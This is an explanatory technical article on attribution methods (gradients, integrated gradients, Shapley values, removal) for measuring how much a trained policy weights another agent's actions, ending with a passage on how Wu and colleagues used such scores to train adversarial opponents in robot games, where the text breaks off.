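# Gradient-based attribution as a measure of how much a trained policy weights another agent's actions

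## What it means for a policy to weight another agent's actions

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much each input to a neural network mattered to one of its outputs. They start with a derivative, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the rest stay the same. They are commonly used on image classifiers, where the inputs are pixels. Researchers have also applied them to agents that act alongside other agents in games, traffic and teams, where part of the input records what the other agents are doing. The attribution for that part estimates how much one agent's decision depends on the other agents' actions.

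Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, is a small example. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Wu, Guo and colleagues, uses a simulated version in which a neural network controls one paddle. At every time step, the network receives 13 numbers describing the ball, its own paddle and the rival paddle, and outputs a movement. The fifth to eighth numbers encode the rival's action.

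A function of this kind is called a policy. A deterministic policy maps each state of the environment to one action, while a stochastic policy maps it to a probability for every action (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). An agent often has only partial information about the state, called its observation. The observing agent is the one whose policy is being examined, and the other agent is the one whose actions appear in the observing agent's observation. The input features that encode those actions form the action block, which in Pong is the four numbers for the rival. The other agent could also be a teammate, a nearby car or the sender of a message.

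The forward pass takes the observation through the network's layers and produces the output. The backward pass starts from one chosen output, y, and applies the chain rule back through the layers to the inputs. This gives the derivative ∂y/∂x for every input feature x at once. The literature calls these derivatives the vanilla gradient.

Training also uses a backward pass, but to compute the derivative of a loss with respect to the network's parameters, which the training algorithm then adjusts. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) draws acting and training as separate processes: an agent receives an observation and produces an action, and the training algorithm sends it a gradient as feedback. In one common arrangement, the algorithm uses global information during training, but each agent later acts only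 on its own observation. A teammate's actions can therefore shape a policy during training even if the policy has no action block. Conversely, a rival that played no part in training can change the policy's output through the features that encode its moves. Attribution takes the trained parameters as given and concerns a single decision, not how training produced those parameters.

### Four meanings of "weight"

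Suppose that the rival paddle is moving up and the observing agent moves up too. Someone who asks how much weight the policy gave to the rival may have any of four things in mind:

- **Sensitivity:** would a slightly different movement by the rival shift the choice?
- **Contribution:** how much of the present output belongs to the rival's movement, as opposed to the ball and everything else?
- **Counterfactual effect:** would the observing agent have chosen differently had the rival moved down?
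- **Outcome:** does the dependence on the rival win or lose points?

The vanilla gradient measures only sensitivity. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, distinguishes sensitivity, which has units of output per unit of input, from contribution, which has units of output. Its example is the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) with both inputs at zero. The derivative is 1 with respect to X₁ and 0 with respect to X₂, so the output is sensitive only to X₁. But the output is 1, and all of it comes from cos(X₂).

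Contribution also has to be measured relative to a reference input, called the baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes local attribution, which describes the effect of infinitesimal changes around the input, from global attribution, which describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. One of its examples is a linear model with derivatives of 1.05 and 10. If the first input is 1,000 above its baseline and the second is 1 above, the first accounts for 1,050 units of output and the second for 10, although the second has a much steeper slope. The paper treats local and global attribution as separate tasks that converge only for linear models, where the slope is constant between the baseline and the current input.

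In a nonlinear model, an input can determine the output even where the output's sensitivity to it is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat stretch the function is saturated, so its gradient is zero even though the input is the only reason the output is 1. A Pong policy that commits fully to "up" once the rival's speed passes some threshold would behave the same way. Above the threshold, its sensitivity to the rival's speed would be zero, even though that speed is the reason for the move.

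A counterfactual effect involves a change of realistic size, such as from up to down, and a slope at one point may predict it badly. One can make the change by overwriting the action block and leaving the other 9 numbers alone, or by letting the rival actually move down and waiting for the consequences to reach the observation. The difference matters in an example from *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025). Two agents on a grid must both reach a target to earn a shared reward, and a lock closes off the second agent's path to the left. While it is closed, the second agent's policy favours moving down but keeps some probability on going left in case the lock opens. When the first agent steps on a key, the lock opens and the probability shifts to the left. The first agent's step has altered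 the second agent's policy, but partly by changing the state of the lock. A measurement confined to the features that describe the first agent would miss that part of the effect.

The grid also separates effect from outcome. If the key had opened a different set of locks, the second agent would have gained extra moves that did not help it reach the target. Selmonaj and colleagues note that no earlier work had examined whether influences on policies, measured with information-theoretic methods like theirs, correspond to changes in expected reward.

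### Choosing the output

A gradient is taken of a single number, and a policy usually has several that could be used. For a policy that picks from a list of actions, the number can be an action's probability, the logarithm of that probability, or the action's logit, which is the raw score the network computes before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. For a policy that controls continuous movement, the probability of any exact action is generally zero, so the usual choice is the mean action, such as the average torque on a joint. A policy that moves several joints has a separate gradient for each. Many agents also produce a value estimate, a prediction of future reward. In the Pong agent, the value and policy networks share parameters, but the gradient of the value estimate measures how sensitive predicted reward is to each input, and it may rank the inputs quite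 differently from the gradient of the action.

The gradient of a single logit is an unreliable measure of how much a policy weights another agent's actions, because it can change while the policy stays the same. For example, a Pong policy might have two actions, up and down, with logits 2r and −r, where r is the rival paddle's velocity. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, 3r, so adding the same quantity to both leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The derivative of the "up" logit with respect to r is 2, but subtracting 2r from both logits makes it 0, and adding 5r to both original logits makes it 7.

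Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove more generally that adding the same function of the input to all the logits leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of that function. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters an image classifier in this way, making the logits depend strongly on one corner of a late layer. This changes heatmaps computed from the logits but not those computed from the probabilities. The training loss is at the same minimum for both networks, so it doesn't distinguish them either. Logit gradients in ordinary networks nevertheless tend to look sensible, which Srinivas and Fleuret treat as a puzzle. They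 hypothesize that ordinary training happens to make the logits track how the data are distributed, which is different from how the network discriminates between classes.

The shift does not change probabilities, log-probabilities or the gap between two logits, but these measures are not interchangeable. When r is 0 in the Pong example, the derivative is 0.75 for the probability of moving up, 1.5 for its logarithm and 3 for the gap. When r is 2, the policy moves up with probability 0.998, and the derivative of that probability falls to about 0.007 while the gap's derivative is still 3. A near-zero probability gradient may therefore mean only that the policy is already almost certain to take one action, and anyone comparing attributions across time steps has to allow for that.

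The remaining choice is how to combine the attributions of the several features in an action block into one value. Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2023), in *MAEA*, studied simulated household robots whose policies receive a camera image, a written instruction and the robot's own previous action. They computed each feature's attribution for the probability of the most likely action, then combined the attributions in each block with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), which gives little weight to many tiny values. Using the largest single value or the sum of the magnitudes would have given different shares. They also ran the measurement on untrained networks with random parameters, and in two of the four architectures most of the attribution already went to the previous action. A block's large share can therefore come from the network's architecture, and comparing the trained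 network with its untrained state helps show how much came from learning.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the most careful account of what an attribution for an agent is supposed to explain. Its framework, SVERL, uses Shapley values from game theory, which credit a feature with its average effect on a result over all the orders in which the features can be added. The result can be a behaviour, an outcome or a prediction. Behaviour is the probability of an action, or the mean action. An outcome is a consequence of acting, typically the expected return, which is the expected total reward to come. A prediction is an estimate of that return.

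Their example is a car that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. It follows the arrow if it is visible and otherwise turns at random. Each move subtracts 1 point from the return, and reaching the goal adds 10. At the first junction the arrow points right, which raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so the arrow gets a credit of 0.5 for behaviour and the distance gets none. Both turns lead to the goal by routes of equal length, so the return is 8 whether or not the arrow is visible, and the arrow's credit for the outcome is zero. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected return is 9 with the arrow and 4 without it, so the arrow's credit for the outcome is 5.

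Attributing a prediction gives a different result again, because the distance receives credit even though this car never uses distances to steer. An observer who knows only that the car is at one of the two junctions expects a return of 8.5. After learning that the sign reads 10 miles, the observer lowers the estimate to 8, and the distance receives a credit of −0.25, half of the drop.

The same split applies to an opponent's moves. Beechey and colleagues consider a game of noughts and crosses between two players that never err. The opponent has two squares in a line, so the player must block. Those two squares get the most credit for the outcome, because a player that couldn't see them might fail to block and lose. But every square scores zero for the predicted return, because these players always draw and so no square helps predict the result. Someone who relied on attributions of the value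 estimate would conclude that the opponent's moves were irrelevant, even though they forced the player to block.

Shapley values also require a decision about what a policy does when a feature is missing. Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over the states that the agent actually visits and that match the features still present. Under that rule, the arrow and the distance at the first junction each get 0.25 for behaviour, because either one is enough to identify the junction. The distance gets credit even if the policy never reads it. Similarly, in Pong, a rival that always chases the ball would get credit even if the network ignored it, because its movement reveals where the ball is going. Drawing the missing features independently of the rest gives an unused feature zero, as the vanilla gradient does, but it can present the policy with states that could never occur. Zero for an unused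 feature seems the better answer when the question is only whether a network uses its action block. Averaging over visited states is better suited to measuring what the rival's movement reveals.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is the degree to which an attribution matches what the model computes. The literature uses "faithfulness" as a synonym (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). The standard is the model, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts with what a human would do given the same input. An attribution that gives the rival paddle no weight may therefore be correct even if it looks absurd to a Pong player.

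Turning the definition into a test is harder because established tests of attributions can disagree. For example, a policy might move up if the ball is rising or if the rival is moving up. When both are true, an attribution might name the rival's movement as the important feature. The sufficiency test keeps only the named features and checks whether the output stays the same. The attribution passes, since the rival's movement is enough to make the policy move up. The comprehensiveness test removes the named features and checks whether the output changes. Here the attribution fails, because the ball is still rising and the policy still moves up. A third test, infidelity, checks whether the attribution scores predict how much the output changes when the input changes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

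They trace the disagreement to the requirement, which they call incompletely specified. A list of scores can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and the scores alone don't determine what that claim is. The list can be a forecast of how the output would change, a ranking, or a short list of features that matter. Their analysis concerns prediction models, but a policy's action probability can be treated as the model's score, and the four meanings of "weight" are competing claims of this kind. Some tests also favour particular methods by design. One checks whether the scores add up to the difference between two outputs, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to have this property pass trivially.

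Poupart and colleagues give the lack of ground-truth explanations as the reason multi-agent research needs better evaluation protocols. Nobody knows the true weight that a large trained policy gives to a rival, so attributions can't be checked against it. One way around this is to build small networks whose workings are known in advance, as *XAI-Units* (2025) does, and see which methods recover them. Even then, the correct scores depend on a baseline. If the baseline is a motionless rival, a rival paddle that is standing still contributes nothing by definition, even in a policy that moves up because the rival has stopped.

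## One small policy, measured by every method

Three small policies show how far the standard attribution methods can disagree. In each, an agent and its partner may lift a crate. The agent observes two numbers between 0 and 1: s, its own reading of whether the crate is ready, and p, the partner's signal. The action block therefore consists of p alone. The output f(s, p) is the probability that the agent lifts.

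- **Policy A** lifts if either number is high: f = min(1, s + p).
- **Policy B** lifts only if both are high: f = s × p.
- **Policy C** ignores its own reading and switches from waiting to lifting as the partner's signal passes one half: f = σ(20(p − 0.5)), where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1.

The case to explain is s = p = 1, where all three policies lift with probability 1 (0.99995 for C). The baseline is s = p = 0, where the probability is 0 (0.00005 for C). The output of each policy therefore rises by about 1 from the baseline to this input, and the methods differ in how much of that rise they attribute to p.

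### The slope at the input

The vanilla gradient entered deep learning with Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a classifier's score. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would give the ranking directly. A deep network is not a weighted sum, so they replaced it, close to the image in question, with its first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function that has the same value and slopes at that point. The weights of that function are the derivatives:

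gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at the actual input x

Simonyan and colleagues computed these gradients in a single backward pass and took their absolute values. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute value across each pixel's three colour channels.

In policy A, s + p is 2, above the cap of 1, so a small change in p doesn't change the output and the gradient is 0. In B, the derivative with respect to p is s, which is 1. In C, it is 20 × σ(10) × (1 − σ(10)), or about 0.0009. Both A and C are saturated, A because s alone already brings the output to its maximum, and C because it has levelled off in p itself.

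*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out that saturation also occurs inside networks. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) has zero output and zero gradient for any negative input, even though the fact that it is off can carry information. The gates that control memory in recurrent networks are sigmoids, which have almost no gradient when fully open or fully shut. A policy with memory can therefore depend on a partner's signal through a gate that passes almost no gradient back.

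The same paper describes gradient times input:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the input went to zero. The result has units of output, as a contribution should. Since both inputs are 1 here, the scores stay at 0, 1 and 0.0009. For C, the output would fall by 0.9999, about 1,100 times the estimate.

Multiplying by the input gives no credit to any input whose value is 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a black ball on a white background. If 0 encodes black, the ball gets no credit even when the classifier recognises it. Likewise, if 0 encodes "stay still", a partner that stays still can never get credit under this method.

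Their own method, SmoothGrad, addresses a different problem, which is that gradients can change sharply over tiny distances. Smilkov and colleagues altered an image too slightly for a person to notice and found that the derivatives for one pixel changed significantly along the way, while the network kept classifying the image correctly. They proposed averaging the gradient over N noisy copies of the input:

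SmoothGradᵢ = (1/N) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x + εₖ

Each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. In the SmoothGrad paper's tests on images, the maps looked best with a noise level of 10% to 20% of the input's range and changed little beyond 50 samples. Averaging the gradients gives the same result as averaging the policy's outputs and then taking the gradient, so SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred version of the policy.

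A SmoothGrad score for a saturated policy means little without the noise level. With a noise level of 0.5 on each input, policy A scores about 0.08, because the slope is 1 only when the noisy s + p falls below 1. That sum has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so it falls below 1 about 8% of the time. At a noise level of 0.2, the top of the recommended range, A scores only 0.0002. Policy C depends even more on the noise level, scoring 0.007 at 0.1, 0.14 at 0.2 and 0.48 at 0.5, while B scores 1 at every level.

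The noise can also create inputs that the policy would never receive. With p at its maximum of 1, half of the noisy copies have p above 1. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such out-of-range samples as a source of noise in SmoothGrad's maps. These samples made up as much as 12.62% in its image experiment. The problem is worse when the input encodes a choice among discrete actions, because almost no noisy copy represents a real action.

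### Removing the partner's action

A perturbation method reruns the policy on a changed input and needs no derivative. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the best-known version for images, in which a grey square covers one part of the picture after another while the experimenter monitors the classifier's output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives the general formula, with a mask that can cover one feature or a whole patch:

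removal score of a block = f(x) − f(x with the block at its baseline value)

For policy A, the score of p is f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1 − 1 = 0. For B it is 1 − 0 = 1, and for C it is 0.9999.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* shows that this score is also an average of gradients. With a zero baseline, it equals the feature's value times the average slope as the feature moves from 0 to that value, with the other features held fixed. In C, the slope is tiny at p = 1 but reaches 5 at p = 0.5, and it averages 1 over the whole range.

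The scores from removing features one at a time don't always add up to the effect of removing them together. In A the two scores are 0 and 0, but removing both features lowers the output by 1. In B the scores are 1 and 1, but removing both lowers the output by only 1. The same paper calls a method correct for subsets of size n if the scores in every such subset add up to the effect of removing that subset. It proves that none of the methods it compares is correct for every n unless the model behaves linearly. Policy A shows why, since n = 1 requires s and p to each score 0, while n = 2 requires their scores to add up to 1.

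### Dividing up the whole change

Completeness is the requirement that the scores do add up for the full set of inputs:

Σᵢ scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of 0.5 for p represents a contribution of 0.5 to the probability of lifting.

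Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, satisfies this axiom by collecting gradients on the way from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

In practice, one computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the straight line between the baseline and the input, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the gradient along a path gives the change in output between its endpoints.

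For policy A, both inputs equal α along the line, so s + p is 2α. The slope with respect to p is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5. For B, the slope with respect to p is α, which also averages 0.5. For C, p gets 0.9999 and s gets 0.

The average needs enough points to cover any steep part of the curve. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends checking the total and adding points if it is wrong, and finds that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring it within 5% of the correct value. For policy C, four points (at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) give a total of 1.32 because one of them lands on the steepest part of the curve. Ten points give 1.00.

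Shapley values reach a complete total without gradients. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players, and several groups later applied them to features of a model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this work together under the name SHAP. For n features, the formula is:

Shapleyᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

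Here v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. SHAP fills in the absent features by averaging over data, while this example sets them to the baseline.

Two features can be added in only two orders. In A, p raises the output from 0 to 1 when added first and contributes nothing when added after s. In B, p contributes nothing when added first and 1 when added after s. Its average contribution is 0.5 in both policies. In C, p contributes 0.9999 in either order.

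| Score of p | A: either is enough | B: both are needed | C: threshold on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0 | 1 | 0.0009 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | 0.0009 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Removal of p | 0 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9999 |

### Reading the table

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give s and p scores of 0.5 each in A and B here, although the partner's role is quite different in the two policies. Swapping s and p leaves both policies unchanged, and the two inputs have the same value and the same baseline, so a symmetric method must give them equal scores. Completeness requires those scores to add up to 1, so any method that is both symmetric and complete would give each input 0.5.

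Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree when the inputs differ. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a zero baseline. This function could describe a policy that walks at the slower of two carriers' speeds. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the slower carrier, while Shapley values split it equally. The paper calls a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients is the only method that integrates gradients along a single path and always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet Lundberg and Lee's three conditions, one of which is that a feature's score must not fall when its contribution grows in every context. These two theorems start from different requirements, so they do not settle which method to use.

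Which method is right depends on the question. For whether a slightly weaker signal from the partner would have changed the agent's choice in C, the gradient's value of almost zero is right. For whether the agent would have lifted with no signal at all, removal is right and the gradient misses the partner's influence completely. In A, removal correctly shows that the agent would have lifted anyway, although p alone would also have been enough.

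The Shapley value averages two numbers, the effect of adding p alone and the effect of adding it last. Keeping them separate makes A and B easy to distinguish, because they are 1 and 0 in A and 0 and 1 in B. Together they show whether the partner's signal was sufficient, necessary, both or neither, and computing them takes four runs of the policy. For a single action block, this pair seems more informative than any one score in the table.

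### Choosing the baseline

All the contribution scores in the table depend on the zero baseline. In C, moving p's baseline from 0 to 0.6 cuts p's score from 1.00 to 0.12 under removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values alike, because 0.6 is past the threshold.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* advises choosing a baseline where the output is near zero and the input carries no signal, such as a black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists other common choices, including the average input, a sample of training inputs and a blurred copy of the input. None of these is obviously neutral for an action, since the average of "left" and "right", for example, may be "straight ahead", which is itself an action.

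The baseline value of the agent's own state also matters. If s stays at 1 in the baseline and only p goes to 0, then by completeness the score of p must equal f(1, 1) − f(1, 0). Integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore give 0 for A and 1 for B, as removal does. The tie in the table thus comes partly from changing both inputs at once. To measure what the partner's action changed in the actual situation, one can use a baseline that differs from the actual input only in the action block. The block's total then equals its removal score, and integrated gradients adds only a division of that total among the block's features.

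Discrete actions add another problem, because their scores can depend on how the policy's formula is written. Designers often use a one-hot encoding, with one input per action, set to 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the rest. Shrikumar and colleagues note that adding the same constant to all the weights of such a group and subtracting it from the bias leaves the output unchanged. For example, suppose the partner can go up or down and the observing agent's output is 2 × up. The formula 5 × up + 3 × down − 3 gives the same output for both actions. But when the partner goes up, gradient times input and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline both give "up" a score of 2 under the first formula and 5 under the second. The scores differ because the all-zero baseline doesn't represent either action. With "down" as the baseline, the scores of the two inputs add up to 2 under both formulas.

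Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, reject the zero baseline for teams of agents on similar grounds. They argue that a straight line to a vector of zeros doesn't reflect how observations and actions change in a game. Their path follows the recorded episode from the current step to the last one, where the value of the future is zero by definition. They join neighbouring steps with straight lines, apply integrated gradients to each line and add up the attributions for each agent's features. The values at the intermediate steps cancel in the sum, so the agents' shares add up exactly to the team's predicted return. This path stays closer to situations that occurred, but an agent's share at one step also depends on everything that happened later in the episode. That makes it a poor measure of how much weight the policy gave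 one action in one decision.

### What complete methods cannot tell

Completeness causes a problem beyond ties between symmetric inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that complete methods can be no better than guessing at common questions about what a model does when one feature moves within a fixed distance of its present value. For example, a user may want to tell from the attribution scores alone whether the output rises or falls as p grows.

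The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **The method** is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify.
- **The inputs** can vary continuously around their present values, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question.
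- **The class of possible models** is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with a simple piecewise-linear shape elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

Under these assumptions, the user has one worst-case chance of being right when the output rises and another when it falls. These two chances add up to at most 1 however the user interprets the scores, and tossing a coin achieves the same total.

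A policy with one input is enough to show why. Suppose that a policy depends only on p, that p is now 0.6 and that the baseline is 0. Completeness then allows only one score, f(0.6) − f(0). Suppose three such policies all output 0.8 at p = 0.6, but between 0.5 and 0.7 one rises, one falls and one is flat. Outside that interval, each can bend so that it outputs 0.3 at p = 0. All three then score 0.5, so the score can't distinguish them. Changing a policy's output at 0 while leaving it unchanged around 0.6 could also give it any score. With more features, the same policies are still counterexamples, because they ignore every feature but one and linearity lets the argument treat that feature by itself.

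The output may therefore not rise with more of the partner's action even if the action's score is positive, and the policy may be sensitive to the action even if its score is zero. The theorem doesn't address how far the output at the input differs from the output at the baseline, which is the question completeness answers.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce such awkward functions. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, however, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and moved single features by up to 10% of their range to find the true answers. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the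 gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (a method that fits a simple model to nearby samples) sometimes did much better, though not reliably. These experiments suggest that the problem isn't confined to the worst case, but they included no policies, so how often trained policies behave this badly remains to be tested.

Three things escape the result. The gradient answers the question perfectly if the changes are small enough, since the slope is exactly what such changes depend on. Linear models escape because they have the same slope everywhere. Finally, a user can simply run the model many times on inputs near the present one. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the output can change by at most L per unit of input, n random runs never raise a false alarm and detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with probability at least:

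1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough to detect the effect of one feature more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten features need roughly 20,000. This favours direct testing when the action block is one or two numbers.

A later paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), proves another kind of limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (deciding every pair). The proof checker Lean has verified the core proof. If two equally good models rely on different features, a ranking that is faithful to both must change between them, so it can't be stable. A rival paddle that always follows the ball would create this situation, since one trained network might use the ball and another the rival. The result limits general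 claims about what training produces, but it doesn't prevent an accurate attribution for one particular network.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values all give credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. For example, an agent's scale might read the weight of a crate plus some vibration, while its partner reports only the vibration. A policy that subtracts the report from the reading gives the partner a gradient of −1, although the report contains no information about the weight. That score is misleading as a guide to which signals carry information about the crate, but it correctly measures how the policy weights its partner, because the policy uses the report.

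### Counting the passes

The gradient's main practical advantage is that the compute it needs hardly depends on the number of inputs, because a single backward pass covers them all. Perturbation methods need at least one new forward pass for each change they make. The table compares the compute each method needs for n input features, using the 13-input Pong network as an example.

| Method | Passes for n features | Pong, n = 13 |
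|---|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient times input | 1 forward and 1 backward | 1 and 1 |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 of each | about 50 of each |
| Integrated gradients | usually 20 to 300 of each | 20 to 300 of each |
| Removal, one feature at a time | n + 1 forward | 14 |
| Removal of one action block | 2 forward | 2 |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | hundreds or thousands forward | hundreds or thousands |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ forward | 8,192 |

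LIME and KernelSHAP both switch random sets of features on and off, run the model on each altered input and fit a weighted linear model to the results. The fitted coefficients are the scores. KernelSHAP uses the weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. Using every possible set would take on the order of 2ⁿ + n³ operations for n features, so both methods sample. Bilodeau and colleagues used 100 samples for LIME on each input. For KernelSHAP they averaged over 100 background examples and 500 samples of feature sets, for up to 50,000 evaluations.

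The differences become very large for images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so removing them one at a time takes 10,001 runs, and exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* cites a perturbation method that took hours for a single image.

DeepLIFT, the main proposal of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activity with its activity at the baseline and passes the differences back in a single sweep, instead of computing many gradients. For policy A it gives s and p 0.5 each, as integrated gradients does. But *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows that two networks that compute the same function can get different DeepLIFT scores.

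Most of the gradient's computational advantage disappears if only one other agent matters. Removing that agent's whole action block takes one extra run, however many features the block has. A backward pass typically takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so removal can take less compute than the gradient. If the other agent has five possible actions, trying the four it didn't take requires four extra runs and directly shows how the policy would respond to each. Shapley values also become practical to compute if the players are groups of features. In Pong, treating the ball, the agent's own paddle and the rival as three players reduces the number of runs from 8,192 to 8. The gradient saves the most compute when there are many other agents, when the important features are unknown in advance, or when someone wants a score for every feature at every step of a long episode.

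*Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) also notes that gradient methods need access to the model's parameters, whereas perturbation methods need only forward passes. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) similarly distinguishes backward methods, which use the network's internals, from SHAP, which treats the model as a black box.

An outsider who can query a policy's probabilities can still estimate its gradient by changing each feature slightly, which takes one extra run per feature. If the outsider sees only which action the policy picks, each probability takes many runs to estimate, and even 100 runs leave a standard error of 0.05 on a probability near one half. The outsider can instead train a stand-in network to imitate the policy and take the stand-in's gradient. That gradient may not be close to the policy's, even if the stand-in imitates the actions closely, because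 two functions can have nearly the same values but very different slopes.

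## Weighing a rival's moves in two-player robot games

Wu and colleagues used a stand-in network of this kind in their 2021 attack on game-playing policies. At every step of a game, they used the network's gradients to score how much a fixed policy's action depended on its opponent. They call this the policy's attention to the opponent.

The main test was You Shall Not Pass, a simulated game between two humanoid robots that start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line behind the blocker; otherwise the blocker wins. The runner is the observing agent, and its policy stays the same throughout. Its network turns 380 input numbers into 17 outputs that move its body. The inputs describe the position, velocity and contact forces of the runner's own joints and the positions of the blocker's joints. The blocker's joint positions serve as the action block, which therefore records where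 the blocker's body has ended up, not the commands that moved it.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) had already trained blockers against this runner by reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for winning. Wu and colleagues added a second objective, which favors moves that would change the runner's next action a lot while changing the runner's observation only a little. They weight this objective at each step by the attention score, reasoning that a change of posture is wasted when the runner's action hardly depends on the blocker. In Pong, their other game, they found that the importance of the rival's four features rose and fell during play.

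The attacker in this study sees the runner's observations and actions but has no access to its network. Hence the stand-in.

### Computing the score

The calculation has five steps:

1. **Imitate the policy.** A network F learns to predict the runner's action from the runner's observation, using recorded games. Its loss ignores errors of up to 0.05 in each output and penalises the square of anything beyond that.
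2. **Differentiate and sum.** For each input feature i, add up the derivatives of all the outputs: gᵢ = Σⱼ ∂Fⱼ/∂oᵢ.
3. **Mask.** Multiply each feature of the observation by gᵢ if it belongs to the action block and by 0 if it doesn't.
4. **Compare.** Run F on this masked input and find the largest change in any output: I = maxⱼ |Fⱼ(original) − Fⱼ(masked)|.
5. **Convert to a score.** λ = 1/(1 + I).

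Wu and colleagues took the idea behind the last three steps from earlier work on image classifiers. If the rival's features alone can reproduce the policy's action, I is close to 0 and the score is close to 1. The score is thus a sufficiency test in which gradients determine how much of each rival feature to keep. Its timing is slightly mismatched, because it is computed from the observation at one step but multiplies a term about the runner's action at the next.

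They say they chose gradients because other methods take too much computation. The runner's observation changes quickly and the weight has to change with it, but methods such as LIME must sample many altered inputs for each explanation. A training run in You Shall Not Pass lasts 20 million steps, so at 100 samples per step, LIME would need 2 billion runs of the network. Summing the derivatives also saves computation, because the sum is the gradient of the total output and takes one backward pass, while 17 separate gradients would take 17.

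This argument supports choosing gradients over sampling, but not over removing the one rival's action block. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that gradient methods differ in accuracy, citing tests on image classifiers, so they tried three of them.

### The formula on small policies

A linear policy with one output, 2a + e, shows a problem. Here a is the rival's feature and e describes the environment, so their gradients are 2 and 1. The mask removes e and multiplies a by 2, so the policy returns 4a, which differs from the original output by |e − 2a|.

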